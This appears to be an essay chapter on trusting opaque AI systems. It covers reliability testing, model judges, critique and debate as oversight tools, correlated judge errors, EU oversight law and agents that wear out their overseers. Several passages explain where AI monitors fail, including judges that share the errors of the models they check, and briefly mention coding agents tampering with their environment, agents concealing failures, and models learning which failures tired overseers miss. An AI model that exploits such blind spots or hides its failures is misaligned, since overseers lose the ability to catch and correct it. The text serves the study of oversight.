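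Kroll argues that a system's inscrutability doesn't excuse anyone. Somebody chose to use the system for a purpose and judged it good enough, and others can ask how they set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. For instance, a lending model might learn that well-dressed people repay their loans. Kroll thinks a reviewer should reject such a model, since nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and applicants could easily exploit the rule. He calls using inadequate technology malpractice. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but they still have to meet a standard of care.

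This is a good answer to much of Matthias's argument about responsibility gaps. The maker of a learning lift may be unable to foresee a particular long wait, but it can decide which waits are tolerable, test the lift against that standard and take responsibility for the decision. The answer works less well for a general-purpose language model, because no single list of requirements covers everything people do with it. A firm that adopts the model for a particular job would have to state that purpose and test the model for it.

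### How many tests are enough

Suppose a tool has the same probability *p* of making an error on every scan, and errors are independent. The chance of no errors in *n* scans is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After an error-free run, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest error rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

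| Upper bound on the error rate | Error-free trials needed | Time at 50 scans a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 164 years |

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester would need roughly 47,000 trials to support a claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000. The bound is also weaker for the errors that matter most. If one scan in 20 shows a bleed, 30,000 scans contain only 1,500 bleeds. Even if the system detects all of them, the tester can only support a claim that it misses no more than 1 bleed in 500.

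Whether that is good enough depends on the alternative. If radiologists miss one bleed in 50, a tool that misses at most one in 500 would be a great improvement, even without a stricter guarantee. Reliabilists can reasonably ask that such a tool be judged against current practice instead of near-perfection.

However, the trials have to be independent. Thirty images from one patient do not count as thirty trials, and rerunning a scan through a network with fixed weights adds nothing, because the answer will be the same. Testers also need to know the right answer for every scan. If the radiologists who label the scans overlook the same faint bleeds as the network, those errors will not appear in its record. With language models, testers also have to worry about flawed benchmarks and models that detect when they are being tested.

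### When conditions change

The bound applies only to cases drawn from the same mix as the test. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, distinguishes between estimating a model's performance from many independent samples of the conditions it will be used in and inferring it from other evidence. The rule of three applies only to the first.

A hospital might test a tool on 30,000 scans without an error and then buy a new type of scanner, which it uses for 1% of patients. In the worst case, the tool gets all of the new machine's scans wrong, and its overall error rate rises to about 1 in 100, a hundred times the original bound of 1 in 10,000. The tool may work perfectly on the new scanner, but the 30,000 trials don't show this because none of those scans came from it. The hospital would need 300 error-free trials on the new machine just to bound the tool's error rate there at 1 in 100.

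Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies from place to place, and note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, differed in reliability between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Kroll recommends regular measurement to catch drift. A reliability claim therefore needs renewing, and between measurements the hospital assumes that nothing important has changed.

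Understanding would be most useful here. An engineer who could establish that the network responds to blood and ignores the scanner would have reason to expect it to work on a new machine before anyone had collected thousands of scans. Shen argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, but grants that it can require much less data and can help when people cannot fully specify in advance what they need from a model. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly considers opacity a problem to the extent that it may undermine generalisation to new settings or joint decisions by clinicians and machines.

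### The patient at hand

A patient wants to know about her own scan, and a low average error rate can hide a high one among people like her. Suppose that 300 of the 30,000 tested scans came from patients who had undergone brain surgery. With no errors in the test, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 10,000 for all scans but 1 in 100 for this group. Shen notes that models trained to minimise average loss can perform worse on minority populations.

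Reliabilists can reply that hospitals should test such groups separately. This helps, but bounding the error rate at 1 in 10,000 in each of 20 groups would take 600,000 error-free test cases, and there will always be a narrower group that nobody has tested. Doctors face the same problem with drugs, however, and they don't refuse to prescribe one just because its trial included nobody exactly like their patient.

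In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) accept Grote's suggestion to add measures of uncertainty to the evidence of reliability. A tool might give 90% confidence for its answer on one scan and 60% on another. Testers can then check whether about nine in ten of the answers marked 90% are right. This evidence is more specific to the individual case, but it is still an average over similar cases and may not hold when conditions change.

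Durán and Jongsma also expect physicians to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality. That is sensible, and it means the radiologist can start from the tool's record and revise her estimate after reading the scan. The claim that average reliability is uninformative about the individual case therefore goes too far. But for patterns that no human can see, she has little to go on besides the tool's average reliability.

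### Contesting a refusal

Reliability is harder to defend as a substitute for reasons when someone wants to dispute a decision. A loan applicant whom a bank turns down can ask it to correct its record of her income if that is wrong. But she may accept every fact and object to how the bank weighed them. Buijsman argues that she can't make that objection without knowing the reasoning, even if she has the data and knows how accurate the model is. He adds that such challenges help correct mistakes over time, so losing them can make later decisions worse.

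Kroll would answer that people can contest the system and its purpose as well as individual outputs. He notes that US credit laws and the EU's data protection law already give people some rights to review and correct. He also insists that organisations make their systems reproducible. The bank could then run the postcode test on the applicant's own file and give her a definite result to dispute, although a few reruns won't show how the model combines dozens of facts.

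Lending also leaves a gap in the evidence of reliability. A later scan can show that a tool missed a bleed, but a bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. The bank may know how often its approved borrowers default, but it could measure its wrongful refusals only by lending to some of the people its model rejects.

Some philosophers object to refusing people without giving reasons, even when the decisions are accurate, because people should be able to speak up for their own interests and plan their lives around the rules. Lowering the error rate doesn't answer this objection. The objection is more convincing for loans, where the applicant has a claim to fair treatment by an institution, than for medical scans, where the patient mainly wants the right diagnosis.

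### When a better tool does not give better decisions

In his main criticism, Buijsman accepts that outcomes are what matter. A person usually makes the final decision, so an accurate model improves outcomes only if that person uses it well. He cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate tool did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks.

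People can also ignore a tool that would have helped them. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a system that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised significantly more cases than the human dispatchers and did so faster, although a smaller share of its alarms were correct. Researchers then ran a randomised trial in which dispatchers received its alerts during live calls. The alerts came without explanations, and dispatchers did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests with them than without them, even though the model on its own would have caught more.

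Hildt notes that nobody has studied why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts, but thinks the lack of an explanation may have mattered. Poor training and the number of false alarms are also plausible reasons, so an explanation might not have persuaded them. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have brought little improvement in experiments, although he cites a few studies in which explanations designed to make an answer easier to check reduced overreliance.

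Reliabilists can reasonably reply that the person and the tool should be tested together. Kroll asks whether explanations improve the joint performance of people and machines on a particular task, and London's proposed trials would measure patient outcomes. The Copenhagen trial tested people and the tool together and showed no significant gain from the alerts in that setting, which the accuracy figures alone could not have shown.

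If the system does better alone than with a person, the same reasoning favours removing the person from individual decisions. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London observes that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods, so their reluctance to step aside is weak evidence that they are needed. But if the Copenhagen system dispatched ambulances by itself, its extra false alarms could delay help for other patients, even if it detected more cases. Somebody would also have to keep measuring its errors, since no dispatcher would be there to notice a change.

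Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final results despite these difficulties, the outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. To find out whether a tool improves results, a hospital would have to test it with its own staff on ordinary shifts, because people who know they are in a trial may check more carefully than usual.

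## The view that checking tools can extend human judgement

Testing a system's reliability requires someone to know the right answers, and for some outputs even an expert needs weeks to work them out. Suppose a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) drafts a contract several thousand pages long. A lawyer would need a very long time to confirm that it does what her client wants, but if a second model points her to three lines that contradict the client's instructions, she can judge those lines in a few minutes.

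Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use a contract like this to explain how Google DeepMind hopes to oversee very capable models. They expect that people will be unable to check such models unaided, just as a human overseer would struggle to say how good a move by the Go program AlphaGo is. But judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and they want to use AI to make judging easier still, which they call "amplified oversight". The goal is feedback as good as a person would give if she knew all the model's reasons and could reflect on them for as long as she liked. Understanding is still the ideal on this view, but the overseer relies on machines for the part of it she needs to judge a particular case.

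Shah and colleagues compare this to the difference in computer science between solving a problem and verifying a solution. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes about two dozen trial divisions, but anyone can check the answer, 89 × 97, with one multiplication. A flaw in a contract is also easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out.

The claim that a contract has no flaws is harder to check, because no short piece of evidence would confirm it. If the second model finds no flaws, the lawyer is in the same position as a radiologist whose tool raises no flag.

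### Tests and model judges

The simplest checking tool is a test that a computer can run. Suppose a hospital pharmacist oversees a language model that has written a program that calculates doses from body weight. She lists 20 weights with the correct dose for each, the computer runs the program on each weight, and she looks into every mismatch. She still decides which cases matter and what the right answers are. If she lists only adult weights, a program that passes every test may still calculate the wrong dose for a premature baby.

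Nobody can write a test like this for whether a reply to a worried patient is clear and safe. For that, the hospital could use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of another model. The pharmacists first write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "warns about dangerous interactions". Software then sends the judge the patient's question, the reply and the rubric, and the judge returns a verdict on each criterion, often with a short justification. People also decide how serious each failure is and which verdicts to review. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) assessed replies to users showing signs of psychosis on seven criteria, including whether the reply validated a delusion.

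A judge can also compare two replies and pick the better one, but its choice may depend on which reply comes first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common remedy for this position bias. The software asks the judge twice, swapping the order of the replies the second time. If the judge picks the same reply both times, that reply wins. If the choice changes, as it would with a judge that always picks the second reply, the software records a tie.

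The size and direction of the bias vary a lot between models:

- *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers. Swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% of pairs with the best of them and 76% with the worst.
- In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first reply won on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. With GPT-4.1-mini it won on 17, which could easily be chance.
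- In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned the other way. Among 908 comparisons where order affected its verdict, it chose the second reply both times in 794 and the first reply both times in only one.

The bias is strongest when the two replies are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Those are also the comparisons a person would most want help with.

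Recording a tie when a model's verdict changes with the order of the options can also discard useful information. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models could tell original machine-learning research from a version with a planted flaw. The models often chose the original in one order but not the other. When the more capable models were right in only one order, the reasons they gave identified the planted flaw more than 86% of the time. An overseer should therefore read the reasons behind an inconsistent verdict before accepting a tie. Swapping the order also doesn't correct other biases, such as a tendency to score longer replies higher.

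### Critiques, evidence and debate

A critique model describes what is wrong with an output instead of scoring it. The overseer reads the output alongside the critique and checks whether each alleged flaw is real. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is a well-known early example. OpenAI trained it with human feedback to find bugs in code written by a model. Shah and colleagues report that people who used it caught more bugs than people without it.

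However, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that people working with CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off between finding more flaws and avoiding invented ones. The overseer can reject an invented flaw after spending time looking at the code, but if the critic misses a bug, it gives her nothing to examine.

Jain and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, went on to build an assistant for checking factual claims. It works in five steps:

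1. It splits a sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It selects word-for-word quotations from the pages it finds.
4. It writes out whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. It rates each claim and the sentence as a whole.

People became more accurate when the researchers showed them only the assistant's search results and quotations. Adding its reasoning and ratings led people to follow the assistant even when it was wrong. With quotations alone, the overseer still has to decide whether a source is trustworthy and whether it supports the claim. She can do that without knowing how the assistant works, but she can't see evidence the assistant failed to find.

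Debate is meant to catch flaws that would otherwise be missed. Two copies of a model take opposite sides, each trying to expose errors in what the other has written, and a person picks the winner, which receives the reward in training. If one copy hides a flaw, the other gains by revealing it, so when a capable opponent points out no flaws, that is some evidence that there are none.

Debate can also greatly reduce how much a human judge has to read. Suppose a lawyer is judging a debate about a contract that has 10 parts, each with 10 clauses of 10 sentences. One debater claims that the contract protects the client. The other picks the part it disputes, then the clause, then the sentence, so the lawyer has to judge only one of the 1,000 sentences. She relies on the second debater to have picked the right one.

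Debate works only if it is harder to get away with a lie than to refute one, and Shah and colleagues say that researchers are still studying whether that is true. A dishonest debater might make a claim in one line of argument and deny it in another. Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of its opponent that has no memory of the debate so far, which makes such contradictions easier to expose. A harder problem arises when one step in a thousand-step argument is false and neither debater knows which. The honest debater then has a one in a thousand chance of pointing to the false step.

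Experiments on debate have given mixed results. Many of the experiments that Shah and colleagues review used reading comprehension, where the debaters could see a text and the judge saw only short quotations from it. Two early studies with human debaters found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. A later one found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4, and another improved accuracy by about 4% by training models to debate. When a weaker model acted as judge and had the same information as the debaters, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge without a debate. Jain and colleagues found that showing people two opposing analyses of the same sentence did not make them more accurate. Most of the models in these experiments were much weaker than those of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well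 current models would debate. But they do not yet give an overseer good reason to rely on a debate's outcome.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

Another approach is to divide the work through routing. The machine labels the cases where its confidence is above a cut-off the organisation chooses, and people receive the rest.

Jain and colleagues tried this on 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models. They ran their assistant 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that gave the most common rating as its confidence. They accepted that rating if the share was above 62%, which left 280 sentences for people to rate. On those sentences, the people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the assistant.

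| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The assistant alone | 87.7% |
| Routing, with unassisted people | 89.3% |
| Routing, with people who saw search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The combination did better than either people or the assistant, which CriticGPT's users had not managed. The gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose a cut-off that worked well on these ones. Routing also leaves some errors that no person would see. The published figures imply that the assistant was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it labelled by itself, which is roughly three-quarters of the errors that remained in the best arrangement. To find such errors, an organisation would also have to send people a random sample of the cases the assistant was confident about.

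Routing has done worse on a broader set of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions that included science problems, long documents and the detection of deception. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing could have added at most about nine percentage points.

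On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. People were slightly more accurate than the model on one of these tasks, so they could have helped, but the confidence scores couldn't be used to identify the cases where they were needed. Xu and colleagues recruited members of the public, and experts might have added more, but the scores would still have sent them the wrong cases.

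### Validating a model judge

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a model judge can screen replies to patients. Its pharmacists label 100 replies as good or bad without seeing any model verdicts, and find 8 bad ones. The hospital then compares their labels with the verdicts of two model judges, one lenient and one strict. The last column shows the results for a judge that approves every reply.

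| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies flagged | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Bad replies passed | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Good replies flagged | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Good replies passed | 90 | 80 | 92 |
| Raw agreement with the pharmacists | 93% | 87% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Share of bad replies passed | 62.5% | 12.5% | 100% |

Raw agreement is the share of replies to which the judge and the pharmacists give the same label. The lenient judge scores highest, although it passes five of the eight bad replies. Most of its agreement comes from the good replies, and a judge that approves everything scores nearly as high.

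Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It is κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each side kept its own proportions of labels but assigned them at random. The pharmacists label 8% of replies bad and the lenient judge labels 5% bad. By chance they would agree on "bad" in 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004 of cases and on "good" in 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874, so *P*ₑ is 0.878. The observed agreement is 0.93, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.878)/(1 − 0.878), or about 0.43.

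Kappa can be used to identify the judge that approves everything, but it is nearly the same for the other two. Both look poor on the scale in *AdversaBench* (2026), where 0.6 to 0.8 is moderate agreement. Yet on 10,000 similar replies, the lenient judge would let through about 500 bad ones and the strict judge about 100. With the strict judge, the pharmacists would have to read 1,900 flagged replies instead of 500. They need these counts to choose between the two judges, because neither summary score shows the trade-off.

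The same thing happens with real judges. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two judges on 1,000 outputs, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 of the violations, and the one with 85% accuracy missed 20. Collot and colleagues recommend averaging the share of bad outputs that a judge flags and the share of good outputs that it passes, because this average doesn't depend on how rare bad outputs are. The average is 68% for the hospital's lenient judge and 87% for the strict one.

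An overall score can also hide a weak criterion. In the psychosis study, kappa between each of three judges and the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall, but from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested whether judges could detect when coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks) overstepped their limits. One judge had a kappa of 0.85 for improper file reading but −0.01 for tampering with the system's environment, which was rare. The paper attributes the low value largely to a known weakness of kappa when one label dominates. Even so, with so few violations, a kappa just below zero probably means that the judge and the human raters did not agree on any of them.

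The hospital's 100 replies are also too few. One miss among eight bad replies is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 47%. To estimate the rate more precisely, the pharmacists would need many more bad replies, which are hard to collect because they are rare.

### Who checks the checking tool

If the pharmacist can't check the model's replies, she may not be able to check the judge's verdicts either. Another judge could review them, but then somebody would have to check that judge too. This regress objection resembles Rudin's complaint about explaining one model with another. Shah and colleagues accept that people may be unable to tell whether a critique is accurate, and suggest having an AI critique the critique, but by itself this still leaves somebody having to check the second critique.

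The usual reply is that each tool doesn't need another tool to check it, because people can test it on cases where they already know the answer. The hospital can assess its model judge using replies that its pharmacists have labelled. Researchers can also plant errors and see whether a tool finds them. *Tampered ML* used a model judge to decide whether other models had identified the planted flaws, but the researchers gave that judge a description of each flaw, which made its task much easier than finding the flaws itself.

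This is a good reply where known answers exist. A pharmacist who relies on a judge because of its measured miss rate isn't trusting it passively, provided that somebody repeats the test when the model, the rubric or the patients' questions change. But the need for known answers also limits how much expert work a judge can save. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. If it takes 1,000 labels to measure a model's error rate precisely enough, the hospital would still need at least 500. The proof is about measuring performance, so a judge may save more work when it is used to find individual flaws that people can confirm.

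The reply is much weaker for tasks whose answers nobody knows. Lawyers can validate a critique model on contracts short enough to read, but they want it for the ones that are too long. Its record on short contracts may not carry over to long ones, just as a scan tool's record may not carry over to a new scanner. Researchers try to simulate this situation by hiding information from the judge or using a weaker model as the judge. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that both setups may be unlike overseeing a system far more capable than oneself. They add that a model may have learned something from a mass of data that no short argument can convey, in which case a critique or debate could not show the overseer the real reason.

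### When judge and judged make the same mistakes

A tool can also be accurate in general and still miss the errors of the particular model it checks. Suppose a model and a judge would each get 20 of the same 100 questions wrong, and the judge marks the model's answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about four questions, so the judge would pass about four wrong answers at most. If they are both wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer to nine of those, the judge passes nine of the model's 20 errors.

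Such overlap is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. When the researchers used models as judges, each overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. They recommend using questions with known answers to measure a judge's errors separately for every model it assesses. A hospital that replaced the model writing its replies would therefore have to validate its judge again, even if the judge had not changed.

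Using a judge from another company doesn't solve the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If this continues, better judges will catch more errors, but a growing share of those they miss may be ones that other models miss too.

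Panels of judges have the same weakness. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. A panel of *k* judges is equivalent to roughly *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes, where *φ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. The human raters also disagreed about some of the sentences, but Kohli found that item difficulty explained little of the shortfall.

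Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons of two systems, one looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. They suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes judges share.

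A different type of tool may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of judge and found that the two tended to err in the same places. The cause is unclear, but some shared errors may reflect conventions that the human raters followed but never wrote into the rubric. If so, a clearer rubric might help more than another judge.

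An overseer who doesn't know the correct answers can still learn something when judges disagree, because two judges that give opposite verdicts on the same reply can't both be right. Agreement is harder to interpret. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out which combinations of errors are logically consistent with a set of verdicts, but it can't rule out that the judges made the same mistakes. If nine judges approve a reply to a patient, a pharmacist can't tell from their verdicts alone whether the reply is safe or all nine missed the same problem.

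## Why some hold that human oversight gives false assurance

A pharmacist who cannot tell whether an AI system's reply is safe may still have to approve it, and the hospital can then say that a person reviewed it. Some researchers argue that such approvals do harm because people mostly cannot do what oversight rules require. In their view, the rules make unreliable systems look safe and leave the person who approved the reply to take the blame.

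### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic loan refusal is an example. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but a person who has consented can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

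Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee glances at each score before a refusal goes out, the bank can argue that a person made the decision and that the article doesn't apply. The EDPS would look at why the employee accepted the score, but an applicant would struggle to prove those reasons.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess credit or help to diagnose patients. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. If a remote biometric system matches a face on a street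 camera to a name, two people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The article also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act names. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this clause for concentrating on providers, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system, and for being hard to enforce. A supplier can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. An inspector can confirm that the warning exists, but can't easily tell whether the radiologist still has it in mind at the end of a shift.

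These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. For stand-alone systems in areas such as credit, employment and law enforcement, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems embedded in products. The bank's loan model would therefore come under Article 14 in 2027, and a radiology tool sold as a medical device in 2028.

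### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 laws and bills. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

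Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision in them. These restrictions also give an agency a reason to add someone who approves the output without checking it. A right to human review afterwards helps only those who know about it and have the means to use it, and by then the decision may already have hurt them.

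Discretion is useful only if officials can tell good outputs from bad ones. Green cites research on live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often depart from risk scores, but in several jurisdictions they frequently did so to detain defendants whose scores favored release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

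Policies that call for meaningful oversight don't define it, but Green finds three recurring elements: the overseer can override the system, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information herself. Officials in most high-stakes settings can already override the system, often with bad results. Explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice. Even when people don't simply adopt a risk score, seeing one leads them to give risk more weight than they otherwise would, usually without noticing.

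Green concludes that human oversight policies make flawed systems acceptable without making them safer. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because if the score may not change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's own worries about errors and bias.

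Oversight policies also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said that facial recognition hadn't failed, though he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy such a system. The officers became a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure as well as their own.

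Green's argument is more convincing about reassurance and blame than about what people are capable of. He mentions one exception, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Some of the other evidence measures overrides by the accuracy of the resulting predictions, but a judge may have proper reasons that a prediction of rearrest leaves out. Such reasons don't excuse treating Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, and an agency that relies on discretion should at least know how its staff use it.

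### The ironies of automation and the control problem

The problem predates machine learning, and in 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in her account of what she called the ironies of automation. Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than people, and then ask a person to check the machine. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The computer weighs more factors than the person can follow, and does so faster, so the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the person's judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, there is little reason to think it is good enough to accept or reject them.

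She added that even a highly motivated person can't watch for rare faults for much more than half an hour. Operators also lose their skills when the machine does the work, so they are out of practice when it fails and they have to take over. As systems become more advanced, more may depend on the operators in the cases the systems can't handle.

Bainbridge's first point assumes that judging a decision takes the same ability as making it. This is often untrue. For example, a lawyer can confirm a flaw in a contract that she would not have found by herself. Bainbridge's points about attention and skill don't depend on that assumption.

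In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues applied Bainbridge's ideas to machine learning. They use "control problem" to mean the tendency of people who supervise a reliable system to become complacent, rely on it too much or doubt themselves. They trace it to limited mental capacity, limited attention, attitudes towards the machine, and skills weakened by disuse. They concentrate on attitudes, arguing that people become careless with a reliable tool but stay alert with a visibly bad one.

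A better tool can therefore leave patients no safer. In this invented example, a radiologist checks 1,000 scans with each of three tools, and checks less carefully when the tool is more reliable.

| Errors the tool makes | Share she catches | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 50 | 10% | 45 |
| 1 | none | 1 |

The tool with 50 errors makes a quarter as many as the worst tool, but slightly more errors reach patients with it. She has stopped checking the best tool's output, but this makes little difference to patients.

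Zerilli and colleagues argue that organisations should generally not use decision tools where the stakes are high unless the tools are significantly better than humans, because complacency is then no longer dangerous. They also suggest dividing a decision into parts and automating only those that a machine can do almost perfectly. At a border, for instance, electronic gates can check passports while officers deal with customs. In some cases they would allow an obviously imperfect tool, because people remain wary of it, but they urge great caution.

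Their standard is ambiguous, because a system can be "better than human" and still far from "almost perfect". They cite software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, compared with 60% for a group of 83 legal experts, and suggest that if such gaps widened, it would not much matter if people simply followed the system's advice. But this software was still wrong in one case out of four, and someone who has stopped checking its predictions will catch none of those errors. Deferring to it would improve on the experts working alone, but might do worse than a good division of labour, like the routing that outperformed both people and machine in Jain and colleagues' experiment. An organisation would also have to prove that a tool is almost perfect, which can take tens of thousands of tests.

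### Agents that wear out their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems built on language models that use other software to carry out many steps on their own. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires.

Suppose a scanner breaks down and a hospital clerk asks an agent to move 40 appointments. The agent requests permission to open the calendar, read the patient list, draft a message and send it. After 30 harmless requests, the clerk approves the next one without reading it, and the agent cancels the wrong clinic. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. They don't think the hospital could avoid it by testing the agent in advance, because nobody can list everything such a flexible system might do. Checking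 the finished schedule would be too late if the cancellations had already gone out.

The clerk also makes fewer appointments herself, so she may gradually lose her sense of which changes look odd. A newcomer who has always used the agent may never develop that sense. The Internet Society's *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents* (2026) argues that the approval prompts and pause buttons agent builders offer work only when users can recognise a mistake and intervene before its consequences spread.

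Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly use people's approval as a training signal. If tired overseers approve plans because they read smoothly, training may reward the model for plans that are simpler, more confident and easier to skim. Overseers would then check even less, making their approvals an even less reliable signal. The model might also learn which failures people tend to overlook. Through training, the clerk's fatigue would then affect people who had never used her hospital's agent.

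Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as hypothetical. They cite evidence for parts of it, such as users' preference for models that agree with them and agents that conceal failures, but nobody has yet shown the whole loop at work. Some of their evidence that abilities decline comes from users' own reports or from tasks such as essay writing, which is quite different from supervising an agent.

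Critics may reply that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while its plan is still changing. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers and employers to redesign the work around what people can manage, rather than abolish human oversight.

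### Moving the scrutiny to institutions

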